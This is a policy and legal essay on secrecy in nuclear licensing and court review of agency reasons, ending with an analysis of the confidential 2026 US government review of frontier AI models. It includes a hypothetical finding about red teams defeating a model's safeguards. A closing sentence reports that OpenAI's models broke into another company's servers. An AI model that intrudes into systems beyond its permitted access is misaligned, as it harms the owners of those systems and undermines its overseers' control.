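Critics worried mainly that the plant would help other countries or terrorists make nuclear weapons. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken much further, material for a bomb. Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy* (2012) describes the fear that a more efficient process would make bomb material easier to produce. Arjun Makhijani, a nuclear scientist, told WHQR that the process's low energy use made it more attractive to countries or terrorists seeking weapons, and pointed out that the centrifuge designs behind Pakistan's arsenal had come from Europe. A company spokesman answered that countries seeking weapons had simpler methods available, and that the company had strong reasons to protect a multibillion-dollar investment.

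In November 2010 the American Physical Society, an association of physicists, petitioned the NRC to require a proliferation assessment from anyone applying to build an enrichment plant. The society argued that Global Laser Enrichment had already commissioned one without revealing secrets, delaying the project or adding much to its cost. The company said its independent panel had found the technology no more vulnerable than existing methods, but it did not submit the assessment with its application, and the NRC did not consider it.

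The NRC issued the licence while the petition was still pending, as its chairman, Allison Macfarlane, confirmed in an October 2012 letter. The agency rejected the petition in June 2013. It argued that a private company lacks the intelligence needed for a useful assessment, that the State Department had already assessed SILEX before the technology came to the United States from Australia, and that a licensing case was the wrong place to set national policy on nuclear weapons. It also said its rules already protected the technology and material at each plant.

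The NRC was probably right that a company cannot judge which governments might try to copy its technology, but that is a reason for the government to make the assessment. The assessment the NRC cited was from 1999, a decade before the company applied to build a full-scale plant. The society had suggested that NRC staff work with other agencies to review each company's assessment, which would have dealt with part of the problem.

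A better procedure for handling secrets would not have addressed this objection, because judges with security clearances can examine only the questions that the law and the agency treat as relevant. The NRC had decided that a proliferation assessment was not part of the case.

### The second laser plant

The company never built the Wilmington plant. Under new owners, it applied to build one in Paducah, Kentucky, and parts of that application were classified too. In March 2026 the NRC planned another mandatory hearing, in which a board would check the staff's review, this time mostly in writing.

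The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC to halt Global Laser Enrichment's licensing process. Among other things, it questioned whether the company's deal with the Department of Energy for uranium left over from an older plant was legal. A board rejected the request in July, and the group appealed, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026).

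In August the commissioners cancelled the mandatory hearing. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026) reopened the contested case that the board had closed in July and declared that it counted as the hearing the law requires. The agency had issued the licence by December 1, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The NRC (2026) said the review took 16 months and finished two months early.

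The Wilmington hearing was closed to the public, but three judges with access to the classified evidence questioned the staff about it. At Paducah, no board appears to have questioned the staff about such evidence before the NRC issued the licence. A second official review is more valuable when the public cannot read part of a safety case, and the NRC removed that review at Paducah, where outsiders had no other way to check the part they could not read.

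### Whether secrecy excuses an agency from analysis

An agency that cannot publish an analysis may be tempted to skip it. US courts have considered this problem under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and tell the public what they found.

The leading precedent is *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. The Navy had built ammunition stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but for security reasons it would not confirm or deny that it planned to keep any there. Opponents wanted it to publish a study of the environmental risks. The Court held that freedom-of-information law determined what the Navy had to publish, so it could keep a classified study secret. But a plan to store nuclear weapons could require the Navy to prepare a study for its own use. The Court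 also concluded that judges could not check whether the Navy had complied, because whether a plan existed was secret, so nobody outside the government could enforce any such duty.

When Pacific Gas and Electric asked to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the stored fuel. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, that nobody could calculate the risk, that the law did not require worst-case studies, and that a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security issues.

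In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four reasons. On secrecy, it relied on *Catholic Action* and held that security could justify changing the procedure, for example by limiting what the public saw, but did not create a "NEPA waiver". The NRC had to do the analysis even if it could not publish all of it.

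After this victory, the NRC's staff studied a possible attack and concluded that it would have no significant environmental impact. The group asked for a closed hearing to challenge the restricted evidence, but the commissioners refused. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld both the refusal and the staff's conclusion. The law therefore required an analysis but did not entitle the group to test the secret part of it. A German court was stricter about a similar spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel and annulled its licence in 2013.

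The same thing happened when opponents challenged a Navy development in San Diego. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had to consider a terrorist attack, then accepted the Navy's finding that the effects would not be significant. Having to analyse attacks may have made officials think harder about them, but it did not block either project.

Not all courts have followed the Ninth Circuit. In 2009 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled that the NRC did not have to study an airborne attack before renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009). The ruling let the NRC keep limiting its study of terrorism to plants in the Ninth Circuit's territory.

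Under that practice, the commissioners told their staff to consider terrorism when reviewing an enrichment plant that the French company Areva wanted to build in Idaho, which is in the Ninth Circuit. They gave no such instruction for the Wilmington plant in North Carolina, which was under review at about the same time. Jaczko, then the chairman, objected in a statement attached to the 2010 hearing notice. He called the difference arbitrary and said that the NRC now knew it could analyse the effects of an attack and publish meaningful results without revealing classified information.

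Jaczko's point is strong evidence against the NRC's earlier position that such an analysis would be useless, because by 2010 the agency had experience doing it. He showed that secrecy was a poor reason for leaving people in North Carolina with less information than people in Idaho, though he did not show that the results had improved any decision.

### Documents withdrawn after September 2001

While the NRC was refusing to analyse terrorist attacks in licensing cases, it twice removed large numbers of documents from public view because terrorists might use them.

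| | October 2001 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC closed | Its public website | ADAMS, its online document library, and its electronic hearing files |
| Main concern | Descriptions and drawings of power reactors and fuel plants | Documents about research reactors and users of radioactive materials |
| What came back | The website after a week, with more content into 2002 | Waste-repository and reactor hearing files first, then other documents in stages |
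| What stayed out | Emergency plans, plant information books, spent-fuel data and other categories | Documents that failed new screening criteria |

The NRC reported that it removed more than 1,000 documents from its website after the September 11 attacks (NRC, 2004). It had previously thought them safe to publish. None was classified or contained Safeguards Information, because the agency had never allowed such material on the site.

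The security benefit is hard to judge. The NRC admitted in its *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001) that people could still get the emergency plans and plant information books on paper or microfiche in many places. It wanted to stop making them "conveniently available". That might have slowed a careless attacker, but probably not a determined one. The NRC also recorded in internal notes that other organisations' websites held more sensitive material than its own.

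The harm to people taking part in licensing was easier to see. In 2001 public-interest groups asked the NRC to suspend licensing until the website returned. In 2004 the agency kept its cases going and told people to request urgent documents one at a time, though it accepted that some schedules might need extending. It said companies had no special access to ADAMS while it was closed, but a company already had the documents about its own plant, so the closure mostly hurt the company's opponents.

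The NRC shut down its library in 2004 after learning that specific documents in it might help an attacker, and said it could not remove them quickly any other way. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004) thought the shutdown had more to do with officials' embarrassment than with national security. The NRC's explanation is more convincing for the shutdown itself. Embarrassment may have affected how broadly the agency acted, but nothing in the public account proves that.

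Representative Edward Markey asked the NRC how terrorism could be too speculative for a licensing hearing but serious enough to close a public library. The NRC replied in December 2004 that it had not directly compared the two threats and that both decisions served its mission to protect the public. It could have reconciled the decisions by arguing that withholding a document takes little effort and analysing an attack takes a lot, but it did not. Eighteen months later, the Ninth Circuit rejected the NRC's refusal to analyse attacks.

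Markey had also asked in November 2001 for a list of the withdrawn documents and the reasons for removing them. The NRC did not answer until the same December 2004 letter, in which it apologised for the delay and listed 11 categories rather than individual documents. An outsider could not request a report or challenge its removal without knowing it existed. The Wilmington judges handled this better in 2012, because their exhibit list identified even the secret exhibits by number, general subject and type of restriction.

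## Written reasons and what courts require of them

Published reasons let critics argue with a decision and determine how a court will judge it. In the United States, a court usually considers only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. British, Canadian and German courts also examine official reasons, but they differ in how they respond when the reasons are thin or the evidence is secret.

### Why the agency's own reasons count

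The US rule comes from *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, a 1943 Supreme Court case usually called *SEC v. Chenery*. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to treat their stock like everyone else's, saying that fairness principles already established by the courts required this. The justices found that those principles did not support the order. The SEC might have justified it on other grounds, but it had not made the necessary findings, so the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) sent the case back.

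After the managers won, the SEC reconsidered, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The *Chenery* rule stops government lawyers from inventing a justification during the lawsuit, but it does not guarantee a better outcome. Courts may also disregard reasons written too late. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to rely on a memo that the homeland security secretary had written nine months after the government cancelled a programme for young immigrants.

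The reasons also have to make sense. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary". *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983) is the leading case on what that means. The federal road safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected manufacturers to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, which had never explained why it did not just require airbags. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data, explain how the facts support its choice and address the important aspects of the problem.

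### The parts of an adequate finding

A finding that meets these requirements states the test, gives the evidence, explains why the evidence does or does not meet the test, and answers the main objection. Suppose officials approved an AI model with this finding: "Testing confirmed that the safeguards are adequate and that release poses no unacceptable cyber risk." Nobody could tell what "adequate" meant or how hard the testers had tried. The table shows a rewritten version with invented figures.

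| Part | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| Test | The policy allows general release if the safeguards reliably stop users from obtaining a working attack on a well-defended network. |
| Evidence | Two teams spent 400 hours trying to defeat the safeguards on the release version. They succeeded three times in the first week. The developer fixed those faults, and neither team succeeded in the last 150 hours. |
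| Inference | The testers had more skill and time than most users, so the result supports release. It does not prove that nobody can defeat the safeguards, so the developer must report any new method within 24 hours. |
| Answer to the main objection | One evaluator argued that a well-funded group would try for much longer than 400 hours. We agree, so this approval lasts 90 days, and we will review the developer's reports before renewing it. |

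A critic could now argue that 150 hours is too short or 90 days too long, and a court could check whether the officials had dealt with the evaluator's point, but the text contains nothing that would help an attacker.

Decisions often mix good and poor findings. At Vogtle, the commissioners gave reasons for the squib-valve condition but not for each topic that was not mentioned at the hearing. Leaving out those reasons is easier to defend when the staff has published a long report on the same topics. US courts expect an agency to answer only the significant comments.

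### What courts have required of the NRC

*Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) began with a rule that assigned standard figures to the environmental effects of reactor fuel, including its waste. Licensing boards could use the figures without debating them in each case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the part on waste because it thought the agency's procedures had not tested the evidence well enough. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that judges generally cannot make an agency follow procedures that Congress has not required. But it sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the evidence supported the rule. A court can therefore overturn an agency's rule for weak evidence even if the agency was allowed to refuse cross-examination.

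The Supreme Court reviewed the same rule again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its boards to assume that waste in a permanent repository would never leak, although no such repository existed. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Many predictions about AI models would fit that description. But the NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and explained why cautious assumptions elsewhere in its figures made up for it, so an agency that hid its doubts would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

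Opponents did better in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down NRC rules that kept the results of emergency rehearsals out of licensing hearings. Local officials and the plant's owner rehearsed their response to an accident before a reactor started up. The NRC considered the results when it decided on the licence, but excluded them from the hearing because rehearsals took place late and disputes about them could delay the plant. The court held that because the NRC relied on the rehearsals, the Atomic Energy Act entitled an opponent to a hearing on them.

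In 1990 the same court upheld the stricter tests for contentions that the NRC had adopted the year before. Under these rulings, the agency can require objections to be well supported, but it cannot exclude an issue if the licence depends on it. The rulings could matter under the rule of November 2026, which lets the evidence stage proceed before the staff finishes its review. If the schedule kept an opponent from challenging a late staff report, the opponent would probably cite the 1984 case.

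Before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered if that interpretation was reasonable. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still find the agency's view persuasive. *Loper Bright* left in place the deference that *Baltimore Gas* gives to agencies' technical predictions, including those about reactor safety. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, courts must still check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly.

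This could affect the NRC's mandatory hearing. A court would now have to decide for itself whether the public meeting that replaced the sufficiency review is the "hearing" the Act requires. The NRC could cite *Vermont Yankee* and argue that the Act does not define a hearing, and opponents could reply that a hearing normally leads to a decision. Either side might win, but it may be hard to find anyone allowed to bring the case.

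### Who may challenge a licence in court

The obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025). The NRC had licensed a private company to store spent fuel in West Texas for 40 years. Texas and a local business, Fasken Land and Minerals, argued that federal law did not allow private storage away from a reactor. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, let them sue on the theory that anyone could challenge an agency for exceeding its powers, according to ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

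The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Only a "party aggrieved" can challenge a licence, and the Federalist Society explains that a party is either the applicant or someone the NRC has admitted to the case. Texas had only commented on the draft environmental statement, and the NRC had refused to let Fasken intervene, so neither was a party. The Court also held that the theory the Fifth Circuit had used applies only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

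Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Texas and Fasken had taken part enough to count as parties. The dissenters worried that an agency could choose who may sue it. The majority answered that a rejected intervenor can ask a court to review the rejection. Fasken had done this in a separate case and lost, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reports. Such review is a limited safeguard, because the court considers whether the contention met the NRC's tests, not whether the licence was lawful.

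When nobody contests an application, the applicant is the only party and has no reason to complain about an easy hearing. A resident who thinks the new public meeting breaks the law would probably need an admissible contention before challenging it. Someone might challenge the policy itself, but the NRC could reply that a policy statement is not a binding decision.

### Britain and Canada

English courts often require officials to give reasons when they reject expert advice, though not for every decision. In *Dover District Council v. CPRE Kent* (2017), a council had approved more than 600 homes, most of them in a protected landscape, although its planning officers had recommended fewer. The UK Supreme Court cancelled the permission because the council had not properly explained why it disagreed with the officers. Reasons are adequate if they leave no genuine doubt about what the authority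 decided and why, including on the main points in dispute.

The government also overruled its advisers on Sizewell C, a large nuclear power station in Suffolk. The planning inspectors recommended against consent in 2022 unless the developer resolved, among other things, where the station would get its permanent water supply. Like the council in Dover, the minister was free to disagree with his advisers, but he published a long explanation when he approved the station. A campaign group, Together Against Sizewell C, argued that he should have assessed the water supply together with the station. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both rejected the challenge in 2023, accepting his view that the supply was a separate project whose effects officials could assess later.

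The earlier case of *R (Greenpeace) v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (2007) concerned what the public needs to know before a decision. The government had promised the fullest public consultation before it supported new reactors, but the High Court found the consultation seriously flawed because its document contained no clear proposal and too little information on costs and waste. The government consulted again and in January 2008 reached the same conclusion, much as the SEC had after *Chenery*.

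The leading Canadian case is *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), in which an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally start with the decision-maker's reasons and ask whether those reasons form a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. A decision can fail if it ignores a central argument, and a court should not repair it by supplying better reasons. Judges read the reasons together with the file, so if someone challenged the short letter that let construction of the Darlington reactor's foundation go ahead, a court would probably also read the staff assessment the letter cites. The case might then depend on whether that assessment explained how the company had resolved the dispute over the shutdown systems.

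### The Brunsbüttel case

German courts had to review a licensing decision when much of the evidence was secret. In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a storage facility for up to 80 casks of spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant in Schleswig-Holstein. A man who owned a home about six kilometres away sued in February 2004, arguing that the facility was not safe from terrorists who might crash an airliner into it or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

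The state's higher administrative court dismissed his case in 2007, holding that the law on protection against such attacks gave neighbours no rights. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), Germany's highest administrative court, set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the need for secrecy might limit what a court could check but did not justify refusing neighbours any protection at all.

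The lower court then asked for the security documents, but the environment ministry withheld about a dozen of them. German law allows special judges to inspect such documents and decide whether the refusal is justified. In 2010 they upheld most of the refusal and ordered the release of only two items, both of which the government had already disclosed in other cases. The judges deciding the main case therefore had to rely on redacted reports, short summaries and expert testimony.

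In June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) annulled the licence. Its main criticisms of the aircraft analysis were as follows:

| Subject | What the authority had done | What the court found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the aircraft | Left out the Airbus A380, which was not yet in service | Lufthansa had ordered 15 in 2001, and magazines had published enough data for a rough estimate |
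| Fuel entering the building | Used an amount that one crash in five would exceed | The authority's expert could cite no rule for this choice; a comparable guideline covers 95% of cases |
| Radiation doses | Checked only the seven-day dose that would trigger an evacuation | Contaminated ground could also force people to resettle, and nobody had checked those limits |

The first criticism was based on a rule from the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung; Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen aus dem Kernkraftwerk Unterweser im dazugehörigen Standortzwischenlager* (2012). Under that rule, a licensing authority must consider foreseeable developments if it has enough data for at least a rough assessment.

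German courts give nuclear authorities wide discretion over which risks to accept. But an authority has to investigate properly before it can use that discretion, and an important fact that it cannot prove counts against it. If a court finds a gap in the investigation, it cannot fill the gap with its own analysis. A neighbour who sues does not have to show that a better investigation would have changed the decision. These rules resemble *Chenery*, except that a German authority can correct the problem during the lawsuit by investigating further and issuing a formal supplementary decision.

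The authority tried to do this for the A380. It commissioned a study in 2010, kept it entirely secret, and on the last day of the hearing issued a decision that no extra protection was necessary. It told the court that a crash would expose the nearest residents to 0.0014 millisieverts, compared with an evacuation limit of 100. The judges doubted the method, because the experts had extrapolated from smaller aircraft and from other stores. They said the number was not enough by itself, but did not rule on whether the study had corrected the omission, because the other two problems were enough to decide the case.

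The redacted report helped the authority more than the secret one. It left out the aircraft speeds the experts had assumed, but the judges could read that the experts had considered the speeds reached on September 11 and used flight simulators. This partial explanation was enough for the judges to accept the analysis of speeds, approach angles and the building's behaviour, and to find the weak assumption about fuel.

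Herbert Posser, a lawyer who later advised the German parliament, blamed secrecy for such rulings in *Thesenpapier zum Gesetzentwurf zur 17. AtG-Novelle*, arguing that courts wrongly find gaps because the authority is not allowed to show its evidence. His explanation does not fit the two problems that decided the aircraft part of this case. The expert gave no technical reason that the judges could accept for the fuel assumption, and the court found that nobody had ever done the calculation for resettlement. The ruling showed that the authority had not done enough work to know whether the store was dangerous. It did not show that the store was dangerous, a point the state government stressed in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Standortzwischenlager in Schleswig-Holstein* (2015).

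The highest court confirmed the judgment in January 2015, according to the newsletter Strahlentelex (2015). The nine casks already in the building stayed there under an official order. The operator applied for a new licence in November 2015. The federal office that now handles such applications was still assessing it almost ten years later, as BASE's *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2025) shows.

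### How Germany changed the law

Parliament responded in 2021 by writing the authority's discretion into the Atomic Energy Act. Under the new section 44, the licensing authority decides which attacks a nuclear site has to withstand. The government wanted courts to be able to reach a final judgment even when they could not see all the files.

Under the existing procedure, a document either stayed out of the main case or became available to both sides, as the states' chamber of parliament noted in a paper printed by the Deutscher Bundestag. The opposition Free Democrats and Greens proposed letting the judges in the main case read the secret documents while the neighbour could not. The governing parties had promised this reform in 2018, and most of the experts at a parliamentary hearing supported it. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz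 und nukleare Sicherheit* (2021) records that the governing parties changed their minds because a neighbour could lose without learning the reasons. The Social Democrats warned of a "blacked-out" judgment. The Greens answered that the court would otherwise be blind while the authority knew everything. The Left Party thought both solutions were unconstitutional.

The new law might not have saved the Brunsbüttel licence. The law's supporters said that courts could still check whether the authority had its facts right and had not acted arbitrarily, and a licence could fail that check because of a missing calculation. Ulrich Wollenteit, a lawyer who opposed the law, denied that courts had previously ignored the authority's discretion. He was right about this case, because the judges had applied the principle of respecting that discretion and still found the investigation inadequate.

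Letting judges read the files would have been better than asking them to trust the authority, but the court would still have needed the neighbour. He found the magazine articles showing that the authority could have assessed the A380 in 2003. Judges who read only the secret reports might have accepted the claim that the data did not exist.

### What a court could review in an AI decision

An American challenging a decision about an AI model would have trouble even before secrecy became an issue. The White House order on frontier models creates no enforceable rights, but it does not remove rights that come from the Constitution or statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people sue over a final agency decision that harms them. The "party" rule in *NRC v. Texas* comes from laws that do not cover the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Commerce Department, so an outsider would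 not need to have taken part in the AI review, which has no proceeding to join.

The person suing would still have to show a concrete injury and a decision with legal consequences. Courts also decline to review a decision if the law provides no standard for judging it. Congress has not set a test for covered frontier models, and the one the government uses is classified.

| Government action | Main obstacle to a lawsuit | What a court might still examine |
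|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold for a covered frontier model | No statutory standard; classified text | Whether freedom-of-information law allows the government to withhold the text |
| Designating a model as covered | The framework is voluntary, so the designation imposes no legal duty | Evidence that the government made it compulsory in practice |
| Choosing trusted partners | The order gives no criteria, and developers agree to take part | Whether officials excluded a company for an unconstitutional reason, such as its political speech |
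| Ordering a developer to restrict access under export-control law | Congress has excluded ordinary judicial review | Constitutional claims, and whether the order plainly exceeds the statute |

A compulsory order, such as the directive that made Anthropic suspend access to a model in June 2026, clearly has legal consequences. But if officials issue one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, that Act exempts their decision from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so a developer could not rely on *State Farm* to argue that the reasons were poor.

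The remaining claims are difficult to win. When a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist, the D.C. Circuit held in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) that it could argue only that the government had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company failed to get an injunction. A developer might also argue that releasing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The same protection is much less certain for paid access to a model running on the developer's own servers.

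The most useful precedent for a developer may be *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not take the company's property without letting it see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer that lost the right to sell a finished model could make a similar claim if a court accepted that it had lost property. Researchers and members of the public could not, because the government would have taken no property from them.

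Protect Democracy's lawsuit avoids most of these problems because it relies on freedom-of-information law. A win could reveal the rules but would not let a judge decide whether officials had applied them sensibly. To allow that review, Congress would probably have to set a test for AI models, require written findings and say who may challenge them. If a case got that far, officials could not protect themselves by writing nothing down, because US courts have been able since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) to make officials explain a reviewable decision that came without findings.

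## The confidential US government review of AI models in 2026

Until June 2026, the US government published some of its own test results on frontier AI models. By November it had refused to release the rules of its new review or the names of the organisations that receive models early, and its main testing office had reportedly stopped publishing research. Officials made most of these changes over about two months and announced only some of them.

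### What CAISI published before June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established under a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. The May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five.

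CAISI did not publish everything it tested. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes more than 40 published evaluations, but NIST gave that figure for completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The detailed reports CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, for example, reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

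The report on a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on May 1, a month before the executive order. In it, CAISI (2026) gave scores on nine benchmarks, including a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of these, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%. CAISI explained its statistical method and gave the computing budgets for three of the benchmarks. It also described what its own programming test measured but kept the tasks private.

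The report was useful because CAISI's results contradicted the developer's. DeepSeek's figures put its model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. As part of the comparison, the government also published cyber scores for American models, at least for those already on the market. These scores were not approval decisions, because CAISI did not set a pass mark or say whether anyone should release a model.

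In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

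### How section 3 of the order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 and gave officials 60 days to set up the review. Under section 3 of the White House order, it has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
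2. The director of the NSA decides on the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
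5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Press reports generally treat the NSA's director as the official who designates each model. The order is less clear. It has the director decide on the threshold, but says only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" about a particular model.

The order does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days. It sets no safety standard for release and gives officials no power to block a release. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the public must wait after that. The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

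Section 3 does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. The order therefore moved the central decisions from CAISI, which published some of its work, to an intelligence agency.

The White House said at the time that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

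### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. A second-hand account in The Standing names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

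The pause was incomplete at first. CAISI published a 21-page report, finished on July 8, on GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. After another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in late July, CAISI (2026) published a chart of how far Kimi K3 and other models got at each stage of developing a working cyberattack.

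On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about the risk that Chinese models would spread propaganda, and complained that CAISI was no longer publishing results on this subject (Khanna, 2026). By November 8, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, its staff were reporting to the White House and it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

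These accounts are consistent if the pause began with some kinds of report and later widened, but the exact terms of the instruction remain unclear. Treating Chinese open-weight models differently has a security justification, because attackers can already download and test them and so learn little from an official score. But the exception also let the government publicise weaknesses in foreign models while keeping quiet about those in American ones.

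### The directive to Anthropic

Three days after the newspaper report, the government restricted two American models by other means. Most of the details come from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which is one side's account in a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required a suspension.

On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic. Access to the company's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was suspended worldwide within 90 minutes. The bureau had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. Protect Democracy says only that the directive "resulted in" the suspension, so it is unclear whether the government demanded a worldwide shutdown or restricted foreign access in a way that Anthropic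 could satisfy only by shutting everyone out.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited group that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The government has not disclosed who they were or how it chose them. On June 30 the bureau lifted all export controls on both models. Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

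The directive predates the voluntary framework, so it was not an application of it. Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it leaves export-control law unchanged. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that the government can restrict the model either way. This weakens the assurance that participation is voluntary, though it does not prove that officials have threatened anyone into taking part.

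### The framework that only companies saw

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe it. The official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Many observers had expected to read the framework, because the order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework.

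The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a group of companies. Those not invited learned nothing about its contents, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

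### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for the framework and related records. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on August 17 but did not say when it would release any records, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026). When the group sued on September 1, it also asked for a preliminary injunction. Its draft order proposed that the agencies finish their searches by September 15 and, by September 30, hand over the records they could release and an index of the rest (Protect Democracy, 2026).

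Protect Democracy gave three main reasons for wanting the rules published quickly. First, developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the government might apply the rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Second, Congress had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the same executive order, appeared to depend on those protections. Third, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers in July, and the group wanted the rules made public while experts were still discussing how to prevent a repeat.

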